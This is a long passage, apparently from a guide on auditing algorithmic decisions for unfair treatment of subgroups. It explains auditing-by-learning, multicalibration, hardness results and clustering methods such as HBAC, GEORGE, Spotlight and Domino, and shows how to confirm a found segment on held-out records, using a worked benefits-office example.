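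Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each person a value equal to their decision (1 or 0) minus the overall rate. At the benefits office, each flagged person counts as +0.9 and each unflagged person as −0.1. The values for part-time workers under 35 add up to $84 \times 0.9 - 316 \times 0.1 = 44$, which is the number of excess flags in that group. The auditor trains a model to select the group with the largest total, a standard task called cost-sensitive classification. The auditor then reverses the signs and repeats the training to look for groups that the system flags too rarely.

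Computer scientists call the underlying problem weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means the learner does not assume that some rule in the class fits the data well. "Weak" means that if some rule beats chance by a given margin, the learner only has to find a rule that beats chance by a smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that for systems that flag half of all people, an efficient method for either weak agnostic learning or auditing gives an efficient method for the other.

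Because of this equivalence, auditing is believed to be very hard in the worst case, as weak agnostic learning is. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, works on every data set. This holds even for simple search classes, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes or rules based on a weighted sum. The obstacle is computing time more than data. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there can be $2^d$ groups, but the number of records needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to $d$.

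The equivalence is also useful in practice, because logistic regression, boosting (which combines many simple models) and neural networks often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. If one of these methods can predict a system's decisions from protected attributes, it can be used to audit the system on the same data.

### A linear auditor on the benefits data

In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the auditor. To try this on the benefits data, number the four age bands from 0 (youngest) to 3 (oldest), and record part-time work as 1 or 0. The best-fitting line through the flags of the 2,400 honest claimants is

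$$\text{predicted rate} = 13\% - 3.33\% \times \text{age band} + 6\% \times \text{part-time}$$

| Age | Part-time: actual | Part-time: predicted | Everyone else: actual | Everyone else: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 22% | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| 25 to 34 | 20% | 15.7% | 9% | 9.7% |
| 35 to 49 | 10% | 12.3% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 50 and over | 4% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

The auditor returns everyone whose predicted rate is above the overall rate of 10%. These are part-time workers under 50 and everyone else under 25, a total of 1,000 people with a false positive rate of 14.4%. They received 144 flags, 44 more than expected at the overall rate, so their product is 0.0183.

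Part-time workers under 35 have the same product, because the other 600 people in the larger group have a rate of exactly 10% and so add no excess flags. No group that a weighted sum of these two attributes can define has a larger product. The search has therefore succeeded by its own measure, but the 21% rate among part-time workers under 35 is hidden within a much larger group. The auditor can recover the smaller group by raising the cut-off to 15%, since only its members have a predicted rate above that.

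Linear regression can also miss a large disparity. In the example where a classifier accepts only Black men and White women, neither race nor sex alone predicts the decision, so the regression predicts the same rate for everyone and finds no group. Yet Black women make up a quarter of that population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the group's size multiplied by its disparity is 0.125. A weighted sum of race and sex can define this group, but linear regression does not find it. Adding a column for "Black and female" would fix the problem, as would using a more flexible model.

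### Training a classifier against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also used the auditor to train fairer models. They tested this on Communities and Crime, a public data set describing 1,994 American communities using census, police and crime records from the 1990s. The classifier uses 122 columns to predict whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime. The 18 protected attributes include the population shares and average incomes of several racial groups and the racial make-up of local police forces. The groups are therefore made up of communities, not individuals.

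In each round of training, the auditor looks for the group with the largest product under the average of all the classifiers trained so far. The program then trains a new classifier with a penalty for disparities in the groups found so far. The final system is a random mixture of all the classifiers.

Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The trade-offs ranged from an error rate of about 12% with a largest detected product of 0.025 to an error rate of about 21% with no detected unfairness.

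In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues reduced the product on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group of 10% of the communities, this would cut a disparity of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

These figures depend on the auditor finding the worst group, which the researchers checked in the follow-up. They kept only two protected attributes, the percentages of White and Black residents, and computed the product for a grid of 400 groups in every round. At the start, 61% of these groups had a product above 0.02. The classifier was initially more likely to mislabel low-crime communities as violent if they had many White and few Black residents. By round 7 this bias had reversed, and by round 1,301 every group on the grid had a product below 0.0028.

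The linear auditor did not miss a large disparity when there were only two attributes, but the check doesn't show whether the same is true with all 18. The researchers also measured fairness on the records they had used for training, so the disparities could be larger in other communities.

The follow-up compared this method with training that equalises false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. The simpler training left much larger disparities in subgroups on three of four data sets, but did almost as well as the subgroup method on the fourth, which covers law students. On Adult Census, the subgroup method had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds of training.

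### The same idea for scores

When a system produces scores, the auditor can train a model to predict their errors. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, take each person's score $f(x)$, subtract the true outcome $y$, and require that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x)\,(f(x) - y)\,\big] \le \alpha$$

for every test $c$ in a chosen class. If $c(x)$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the group's size times its average error. Including each test's negative as well covers scores that are too low. A system that meets the requirement is multiaccurate.

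In the first section's example, 250 of the 10,000 claimants were part-time workers under 25. Their average score was 13.7%, but 20% of their claims were incorrect. The group's share of claimants (0.025) multiplied by the error in its average score (0.063) is about 0.0016, so the scores fail at a tolerance of 0.001.

Kim and colleagues correct such errors with a loop:

1. Divide people into those with scores up to 50% and those with higher scores, because the two kinds of mistake may have different causes.
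2. Train an auditing model to predict the errors from the recorded columns, once for everyone and once for each half.
3. Choose the model whose predictions match the errors most strongly. If the match is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Lower the scores that this model predicts are too high, raise those it predicts are too low, and return to step 2 with new records.

Kim and colleagues used linear regression and decision trees as auditors. They tested the loop on gender detection from photographs, a partly simulated medical diagnosis task and income prediction. It made predictions more accurate for minority groups even though the auditor had no column for race or gender, because other columns carried related information. They also proved that the loop can't greatly increase errors in an identifiable group for which the original model was accurate. But if the auditor is too flexible for the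 amount of data, the loop eventually starts correcting chance errors.

Multiaccuracy allows errors within a group to cancel. Suppose a group has 100 members with a score of 40%, 30 of whom have the outcome, and 200 members with a score of 5%, 20 of whom have it. The group's average score and actual rate are both 16.7%, even though the first score is too high and the second is too low.

Multicalibration, introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), would detect this. It requires every score value to be approximately calibrated within every group in the search class. The groups may overlap and do not have to involve protected attributes.

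Their motivating example is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same score, equal to the community's average chance of repaying. The score is calibrated for the community, but it harms members who can easily repay. If some rule in the search class identifies those members, multicalibration requires the lender to score them accurately. The same protection matters for algorithms that choose patients for extra care, like the one described earlier. As *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) notes, calibration errors that differ by race can lead to differences in access to care.

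Repeatedly finding groups with miscalibrated scores and correcting those scores can also produce multicalibrated scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are at least as accurate as the originals, measured by squared error. They also prove that the task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so it has the same limits as other audits. People can also search for the groups, as in the bias bounties discussed in a later section.

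Correct scores do not guarantee equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts are accurate, but on dry days city A's forecast is much further off than city B's. They argue that such a gap is not necessarily discrimination, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

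In the first section's example, correcting the scores could even widen the gap in false positive rates. The model already flagged honest part-time workers under 25 more often than other honest claimants. Correction would raise their scores, which could push more of them over the threshold for investigation. Multicalibration alone does not limit wrongful flags, so an auditor concerned about them should check false positive rates directly.

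### What a search can guarantee

The worst-case results do not rule out reliable auditing of better-behaved data. Hsu and colleagues studied halfspaces, the groups that a linear auditor returns. A halfspace contains everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above some cut-off. They assumed Gaussian data, in which each attribute follows a bell curve around zero and is independent of the others. For halfspaces with a cut-off of zero, which contain half the population under this assumption, they gave the first polynomial-time method with a guarantee. For any fixed margin $\varepsilon$, it returns, with high probability, a group whose disparity is within $2\varepsilon$ of the largest.

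In principle, this lets an auditor certify that no half of the population defined in this way has a large disparity. Other researchers have devised tests for whether the data are close enough to Gaussian for the guarantee to hold. But columns such as sex or household type do not follow a bell curve, and a badly treated group is often much smaller than half the population. Running time is also a serious obstacle, because the time for one step grows with the number of attributes raised to a power on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the margin $\varepsilon$ makes that exponent about 16 times larger.

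Hsu and colleagues proved that if no fast algorithm solves a problem called Learning With Errors, then no polynomial-time method can reliably detect whether an unfairly treated group exists among halfspaces of any size, even if it doesn't have to identify the group. Learning With Errors is a problem from cryptography that involves telling noisy equations with a hidden solution apart from random numbers. For the proof, they constructed one kind of data in which every halfspace group is treated equally and another in which some group has a real disparity, and showed that no polynomial-time method can reliably tell the two apart under this assumption.

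*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, April 2026) extended this result to groups containing half the population. This is compatible with the earlier method, which works for a fixed margin, because the new result rules out fast general methods for margins that shrink as the number of attributes grows. An auditor can therefore hope for a guarantee against large disparities in such groups, but not for a fast general method that also rules out ever smaller disparities. Both hardness results describe how difficulty grows with the number of attributes, so they do not show that any particular data set is hard to audit.

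A group that an auditing model returns is much stronger evidence than an empty result. Anyone with the records can verify the group's disparity by counting its members and their flags. If the model returns nothing, the system may be fair, or the model may have missed a harmed group, as linear regression misses the Black women in the cancellation pattern. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up that the unfairness such an auditor detects is only a lower limit on the true amount.

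Commercial optimisation software does not remove this uncertainty, because, as Hsu and colleagues warn, rounding errors and shortcuts can lead it to report that no solution exists when one does. An auditor whose linear search finds no group above the tolerance should report that this method found none, and name the attributes and tolerance used. The auditor can make a stronger statement if the search class is small enough to check completely. The benefits office's plan contains only 345 groups, so a program can compute the disparity of every one and establish that none exceeds the limit in the audit data.

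## Finding segments by clustering and learned representations

Rules and auditing models can only combine recorded columns, and some audits lack the column they need. The protected attribute, for example, may be missing for legal reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that lenders in the United States must treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about their race, religion or sex. The EU's AI Act lets organisations process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues note that it is still unclear how this exception fits with data protection law.

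In other audits, the records are letters, images or long histories. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by relying on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. These models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A rule can pick out these patients only if somebody has labeled every image by whether it shows a drain.

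Clustering programs group people whose records are similar, without needing a rule or a protected attribute. The auditor then compares the harm measure across the clusters.

### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, developed hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) for recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They clustered users by the representations that the recommender itself had computed. Holstege and colleagues adapted the method to tables of records for their audit of the Dutch student-grant rule. Their version works as follows:

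1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one whose harm measure has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split it in two with k-means or k-modes.
4. Keep the split if at least one part has an average harm measure as high as the original cluster's, and both parts reach a minimum size. Otherwise, leave the cluster whole.
5. Repeat from step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

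K-means starts with two points as centres and assigns each person to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and reassigns everyone, repeating both steps until nobody changes cluster. K-modes does the same for categorical data, measuring distance by counting the columns on which two records differ. Each of its centres holds the most common value in each column among the cluster's members.

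Here are ten honest claimants from the benefits office. The minimum cluster size is three.

| Claimant | Age | Weekly hours | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | yes |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | yes |
| 3 | 24 | 16 | yes |
| 4 | 21 | 38 | no |
| 5 | 23 | 40 | no |
| 6 | 25 | 37 | yes |
| 7 | 50 | 38 | no |
| 8 | 54 | 40 | no |
| 9 | 52 | 20 | no |
| 10 | 56 | 18 | no |

**Round 1.** The model flagged four of the ten claimants, or 40%. Suppose k-means starts with claimants 1 and 10 as centres. Claimants 1 to 6 are nearer to the first centre, and claimants 7 to 10 are nearer to the second. The centres move to (22.5, 27.3) and (53, 29), and no claimant changes cluster. The clusters' false positive rates are 67% and 0%, and both clusters are large enough, so the split is kept.

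In round 2, HBAC picks the younger cluster because the standard deviation of the flags is 0.47 there and zero in the older cluster. K-means separates claimants 1 to 3, who work short hours, from claimants 4 to 6. The flag rates are 100% and 33%, and HBAC keeps this split too.

In later rounds, HBAC tries to split each of the three remaining clusters, but none has the six members needed to make two groups of three. It ends with three clusters, of which the young part-time workers are the worst treated. Three flags out of three would be worthless as evidence, but the steps are the same for 200,000 records.

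HBAC uses the harm measure to choose which cluster to split next, but k-means makes the split using only age and hours. HBAC chooses the cluster where the harm measure has the highest standard deviation. For a yes-or-no harm with rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest at 50%, so HBAC tries a cluster with a 50% rate before one with a 90% rate. This order affects the result only if HBAC runs out of rounds, and Holstege and colleagues allowed 1,000.

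The comparison of averages in step 4 never rules out a split, because a cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two parts, so one part is at least as bad as the whole. Only the minimum size determines when the splitting stops. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and chose the one that produced the most clearly separated clusters.

They also added a step that assigns each person outside the original data to the cluster with the nearest centre. An auditor needs such a step to test the clusters on new records.

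Related methods differ in what they cluster. *PEBAM* (Wilms, Sileno and Haned) looks for typical profiles in tables that mix numbers and categories. *Group Fairness in Recommendation Systems* (dos Santos and Comarela, 2025) uses hierarchical clustering to find hidden groups among users of film and book recommenders. criticaldata's *HBAC Clustering* uses the name HBAC for a different procedure, which checks whether representations cluster by protected attribute. It therefore needs protected-attribute labels, which the original HBAC does not.

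### Three methods for images and text

For images and text, an auditor first has to compute a representation, which can come from the audited model itself. A neural network converts its input into a series of lists of numbers and computes its decision from the last list. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar numbers in that list.

#### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a method called GEORGE on this idea. It takes the last list for every record, compresses it to fewer numbers, and clusters each true outcome separately. For the X-rays, it would cluster the patients with a collapsed lung and then those without one. It then trains a new model to minimise the average loss of the worst cluster:

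$$\min_\theta \; \max_{c} \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on record $i$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $n_c$ is the size of cluster $c$.

An auditor needs only the clustering step. On four image tasks where the true subgroups were known, the worst cluster's accuracy was closer than overall accuracy to the worst subgroup's accuracy, with an average gap less than half as large. Retraining with the clusters cut the worst subgroup's error rate by 22% on average, compared with 51% for a method given the true subgroups.

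#### Spotlight

GEORGE places every record in a cluster. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search for a single region of the representation where the model does badly. Each record $i$ has a representation $x_i$, a loss $\ell_i$ and a weight that falls with its distance from a centre $\mu$:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

The method moves the centre and adjusts the width, through $\tau$, to find the highest weighted average loss:

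$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Suppose three records lie at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the centre and have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\tau = 0.25$, their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the weighted average loss is $(0.9 + 0.375)/1.75 = 0.73$. The minimum total weight $S$ prevents the method from returning only the worst record. The method then reduces the losses of records in the first region and searches again to find further regions.

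d'Eon and colleagues tried this on a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. The first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search had no labels for race or age. GEORGE's three worst clusters on the same data each contained faces with the same gender label but little else in common.

The method also worked on text. A model that sorted English product reviews into positive and negative consistently labelled Spanish reviews as negative, and the first region isolated those reviews. A benefits office that scores letters could have the same problem with claimants who write in another language. The results for X-rays and for a question-answering test were less clear. In all these tests, the researchers judged the regions mainly by inspecting them.

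#### Domino

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to describe its clusters as well as find them. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a dog". Domino then assumes that each record comes from one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster $S_j$ has its own typical content, mix of true outcomes and mix of model decisions. The program chooses the clusters that best fit the data:

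$$\max \; \sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation, $y_i$ the true outcome and $\hat y_i$ the decision. The weight $\gamma$ controls how much outcomes and decisions count relative to content. With $\gamma = 0$, the method clusters by content alone.

Suppose the model flags an honest claimant whose letter fits cluster B 100 times better than cluster A. The two clusters are equally common and contain only honest claimants, but the model flags 60% of A and only 10% of B. With $\gamma = 1$, the odds of A over B are $0.01 \times 6 = 0.06$ to 1, so the claimant most likely belongs to B. With $\gamma = 10$, they are $0.01 \times 6^{10}$, or about 600,000 to 1. The claimant would then join a cluster whose letters don't resemble theirs, just because the model flagged them.

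To describe a cluster, Domino averages the representations of the cluster's members and subtracts the average for records with the cluster's most common outcome. It then searches a prepared list for the phrase closest to the result. The subtraction keeps the description from repeating what most records with that outcome share. For benefit letters, it would help Domino return "irregular shifts" instead of "application for benefits".

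### Newer methods

Several later methods tie the search more closely to concepts that people can name. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with models that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a photograph of a mole, and then base the diagnosis on them. It finds the concepts that most affect the final decision when changed, then clusters the model's mistakes by the model's predictions for those concepts.

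In one test, a model had to distinguish land birds from water birds. CB-SLICE traced one cluster of the model's mistakes to size. About 94% of birds labelled "medium size" were water birds, and the model had misjudged the size of some land birds. An auditor would suspect the background, because most water birds in the training pictures appeared on water and most land birds on land, but the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

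CB-SLICE requires a model of this type and a good list of concepts, which few benefits offices will have. It also clusters only the mistakes, so an auditor must still count the people the system treated correctly. For example, if 30% of wrongly flagged claimants work part-time, that is a disparity only when fewer than 30% of honest claimants do.

Other methods use explicit guesses about where a model fails instead of clustering. HiBug2, which Konforti and colleagues used for comparison, tags images and then looks for combinations of tags with poor results, much like a lattice search. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes visual patterns that might explain a model's errors in locating objects, and tests each statistically.

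*CASPER* (2026) describes LADDER, a method for medical images that retrieves sentences about features that may have caused mistakes. LADDER then uses similarity scores to estimate whether each image has those features, so nobody has to label them. *CASPER* itself uses slices, its term for subgroups, in retesting systems built on language models. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) also applies the search to language models. Most of the methods and tests described here still concern images, so auditors of written claims or case histories have less evidence to rely on.

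### Turning images into columns

An auditor can also measure a few visible properties of each image and work from a table of those values. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, did this for gender classification from faces. They estimated lighting from the image's brightness and quality from its sharpness, then divided each measure into low, medium and high. For CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces, they used existing labels such as blur, glasses and make-up.

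CIFA computes accuracy for each demographic group, for each visual condition and for combinations of the two. It leaves out groups below a minimum size and ranks the rest. The researchers tested two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on three public data sets. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Data set | Everyone | Worst single visual condition | Worst combination with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
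| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low quality) | 71.7% |
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright light) | 65.9% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurred) | 91.4% |

On UTKFace, accuracy for the worst combination was 26.4 percentage points below overall accuracy, compared with 5.7 points for the worst visual condition alone. ViT-B/16 reduced the largest gap on UTKFace to 19.5 points but did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on the other two data sets, with gaps of 21.6 and 8.2 points.

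Aslam and colleagues do not give the minimum group size, but the smallest group that can produce the reported accuracy of 65.91% has 44 members, 29 of them classified correctly. For a group of that size, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 51% to 78%. If the model's true accuracy for this group were 92.3%, it would misclassify 15 or more of the 44 members in about one of every two million samples. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, even if CIFA compared thousands of groups, although picking the lowest result probably exaggerated it.

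The CelebA row shows how the search can leave people out. Accuracy on blurred images was 89.3%, so at least one demographic group within them must have had accuracy that low or lower. Yet the worst reported combination had an accuracy of 91.4%. Either the size limit removed the group or the search never combined blur with demographics.

Aslam and colleagues then tried several remedies and repeated the audit with the same groups. On UTKFace, training ResNet-50 to do better on its worst group cut the gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points. But overall accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.4%, which accounts for 2.9 points of the reduction. No remedy worked best across all the data sets and both models. The experiments used one random seed, so some of the differences between remedies may be due to chance.

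Spotlight found Black faces in poor light without any labels. CIFA tests such combinations directly and names each one clearly, but it needs demographic data and an auditor who thinks to measure light.

### Whose representation to use

Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the audited model's own representation. If two groups with the same true outcome have the same distribution in that representation, the model must make each decision equally often for both. A large gap in their error rates therefore means that the groups are at least partly separable there.

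The argument does not apply to every measure of harm. In an earlier example, 92% of the benefits model's flags on carers were on correct claims, compared with 60% for claimants overall. If the model ignores caring duties, its representation will not distinguish carers from other claimants of the same age and hours, so clustering that representation cannot reveal that flags are wrong much more often for carers.

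An independent representation may preserve the missing difference. It is also the only option for an outside auditor who can see the decisions but not the model's internal numbers. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, independent representations scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the audited model's own on their measure of how well known problem groups were recovered. The advantage was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading cue, because a model that uses a cue such as a chest drain has to represent it.

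A search that uses an independent model can miss segments too. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that CLIP may reflect social biases and represent some minorities poorly because it learned from images and captions on the web. An auditor could run the search on both kinds of representation and investigate any segment that appears in only one.

### How much the errors should guide the clusters

Clustering that doesn't use the model's errors groups people by their largest differences, which may be unrelated to the harm. Suppose claimants 1, 5, 8 and 10 in the HBAC example were the only ones caring for a relative, and the model wrongly flagged only them because of it. K-means would still form the same three clusters by age and hours, with rates of 33%, 33% and 50%, so the audit would show only small differences between clusters and miss the harm to carers.

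One remedy is to include the errors as another column. On openresearch.amsterdam, Selma Muhammad describes a version of HBAC for the City of Amsterdam that does this and gives the error column more weight than the others. Too much weight produces clusters that contain all the errors but whose members have little else in common. In the original example, suppose the auditor adds a column with 100 for each flagged claimant and 0 for everyone else. The flags then outweigh every difference in age and hours, and k-means puts claimants 1, 2, 3 and 6 in one cluster. That cluster has a false positive rate of 100%, but only because it consists of the people the model flagged.

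Such a cluster would also pass a test on new records if the auditor used the decisions to assign people to it. If being flagged helps to place a person in the cluster, the cluster will have a high flag rate in any sample. The auditor must therefore assign new people by their other characteristics and look at the decisions only afterwards.

A search that follows errors closely is also more likely to pick up mistakes in the data. In the product reviews that d'Eon and colleagues examined, the individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, such as a scathing review filed under four or five stars. Spotlight avoided most of these because it requires the errors to lie close together. Mislabelled records could still form a segment if, for example, one employee at the benefits office had checked a certain type of claim badly.

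An auditor can check the setting by planting a harm in a copy of the data. The office could mark an extra 20% of honest carers as flagged and see whether the method finds them. In Muhammad's tests, DBSCAN, which looks for dense patches, did better than k-means on synthetic data with planted patches of errors, but k-means found the largest disparities in the real data sets. Finding one kind of planted harm therefore does not guarantee that a method will work on real data.

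### How many clusters, and whether they last

If there are too few clusters, a badly treated group is hidden inside a larger one, but if there are too many, each is too small to test. Dividing the benefits office's 9,000 honest claimants into 20 equal clusters puts 450 in each, which is more than the 282 needed to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. Dividing them into 100 leaves only 90 in each.

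GEORGE uses the silhouette score to choose the number. For each person, let $a$ be the average distance to others in the same cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs to their cluster, and a score near zero means they lie on a boundary between clusters. The score measures separation, not harm, so even the best-separated clusters can hide a badly treated group.

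Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. They therefore made GEORGE create extra clusters and discard those that looked spurious. When they simply raised the number of clusters, the estimate of the worst group's performance became too low and unstable. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding clusters until the fit stops improving. In their test on pictures of digits, the fit and the recovery of known problem groups both levelled off at between 5 and 10 clusters. In a real audit, nobody knows the true groups, so the auditor could not check whether the two still level off together.

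The result also depends on the starting points. In the original HBAC example, if k-means begins with claimants 7 and 9, it first divides people by working hours. One cluster contains claimants 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 and has a false positive rate of 60%, while the other has a rate of 20%. Splitting the first cluster by age would leave only two people in the older part, so HBAC rejects the split and does not try that cluster again. The worst reported rate is then 60% instead of 100%, and young part-time workers no longer appear as a segment.

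Programs usually choose starting points at random, using a number called a seed. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce a result, but a different seed may give a different result. Konforti and colleagues ran each method with five seeds. On one set of face images, Domino's average score for recovering known groups was 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

An auditor can rerun the clustering with many seeds and record how often each pair of people ends up in the same cluster. If the same people form the worst cluster in nearly every run, the segment is stable. It can still be a chance pattern in this sample, and the auditor needs new records to find out.

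### Putting a cluster into words

A cluster is a list of people, so someone has to work out what its members share. For tabular data, Muhammad compares the average of each column inside and outside the cluster. In the COMPAS data, for example, the cluster with the most excess errors contained a larger share of African-American defendants than the others. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya train a second model to identify the features that best explain who is in a cluster. For images, *UDIS* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) uses maps that highlight the parts of each picture that most affected the model's decision.

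Automatic labels can be badly wrong. Konforti and colleagues used two programs to describe a cluster of women whom a model had misclassified. Domino returned "man" and Bias-to-Text returned "native". An organisation that accepted either label could direct its effort at the wrong people.

Even a plausible label may not describe the people the system harms. Suppose the benefits office finds a cluster of 200 letters from honest claimants, 60 of whom the model flagged, and a program labels it "irregular shifts". Someone then reads all 9,000 letters and notes which mention irregular shifts.

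| Letters from honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the cluster, mention irregular shifts | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| In the cluster, do not mention them | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Outside the cluster, mention irregular shifts | 480 | 48 (10%) |

The label fits 60% of the people in the cluster, but 80% of the people it fits are outside the cluster. The false positive rate for everyone who mentions irregular shifts is 84 of 600, or 14%, less than half the cluster's 30%. Within the cluster, the rate is just as high for people who do not mention irregular shifts. The letters must share something else, perhaps their length or the language they were written in, and the auditor should look for it before reporting that the model harms people with irregular work.

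## Testing a group on data that did not reveal it

A search returns the group that looks worst in the records it searched. The system may really treat this group badly, or the group's members may have had more bad outcomes in the sample by chance. The auditor can't tell which from the same records, so they have to test the group on different ones.

### The worst of 100 equal groups

Suppose a system's true refusal rate is 20% in every group, and an auditor compares 100 separate groups of 200 people each. The standard error of each group's observed rate is 2.8 percentage points, so most groups will show a rate between 17% and 23%. But the highest of 100 such rates is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the worst-looking group will show a refusal rate of about 27% even though the system treats it no worse than the others.

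An auditor who tested that group as if it had been the only one would get a p-value of about 0.007. A one-sided test, which looks only for rates that are too high, wrongly flags a fairly treated group 5% of the time at the usual level. Over 100 groups it will flag five on average, and the probability that it flags at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$$

or about 99%.

Picking a group because its disparity looked large exaggerates the disparity, which is called the selection effect. The effect grows with the number of groups. The worst of 10 equal groups would show about 24%, and the worst of 1,000 nearly 30%. It also grows as groups shrink. If each of the 100 groups had 50 people, the worst would show about 35%. The effect exaggerates real disparities too, because a badly treated group is most likely to rank worst in a sample where it was also unlucky.

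Audits that publish one summary number have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six such numbers they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance of the rates across groups, overstated the true differences. In one simulation, a model was right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance was zero. Sampling error alone produces an expected variance of $0.8 \times 0.2/50 = 0.0032$, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. An auditor who compared 15 age bands with 40 languages could therefore conclude that the model was less fair by language, simply because there were more language groups and they were smaller.

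Correcting the variance is simple: subtract the average squared standard error of the groups. Putting an interval around the result is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing records and recalculates the variance each time. In 1,000 simulations with equal groups, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance, even with the correction, because resampling adds a second layer of sampling error. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers, 99.7% of the intervals contained it. In their test of a model trained on Adult Census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed by race and by age, while the corrected ones were compatible with no difference.

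### When nobody knows how many groups were compared

An auditor who tests a list of 100 groups knows how many chances there were for a fluke. An adaptive search, which uses the results so far to decide where to look next, gives no such count. A tree algorithm compares every possible cut in age before selecting one. A clustering program could have returned different groups with another seed or minimum size, and the auditor may have tried several of each before choosing a version. If the final output contains three segments, correcting for only three tests would leave out all the other groups the search could have returned.

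*Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) describes the mistake in programs that search for rules in data. Some of these programs apply a significance test only to rules that already look strong, and correct for the number of tests. They should correct for the number of rules they chose from. If the benefits office computes the false positive rate for 8,909 groups and tests the 20 highest, it should correct for 8,909 comparisons rather than 20.

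To measure the effect, Webb generated 100 data sets, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated yes-or-no columns. The program searched for the 1,000 strongest rules linking the columns and kept only those that passed a test at the 5% level. It returned 1,000 rules for every data set, all of them false. There were about 12 billion possible rules, so 1,000 could easily pass the test by chance.

### Splitting the records

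The standard remedy is to search one part of the audit data and test on another:

1. Divide the people at random into a discovery sample and a confirmation sample. If someone has several records, keep them all in the same part.
2. Search the discovery sample with any methods, settings and seeds.
3. Choose a short list of segments and write down exactly who belongs to each, along with the harm measure, the comparison group and the test.
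4. Apply those definitions to the confirmation sample and run each test once.
5. Correct for the number of segments on the list.

In step 3, the auditor freezes the segments. If a segment is defined by a rule such as "part-time and under 25", the auditor just writes down the rule. For an auditing model, the auditor saves the trained model and its cut-off, and for clusters, the centres used to place new people. Holstege and colleagues warn against using the confirmation sample to choose settings such as the minimum cluster size. An auditor who sees a weak result and changes "under 25" to "under 27" has started a new search and needs new records to test the new segment.

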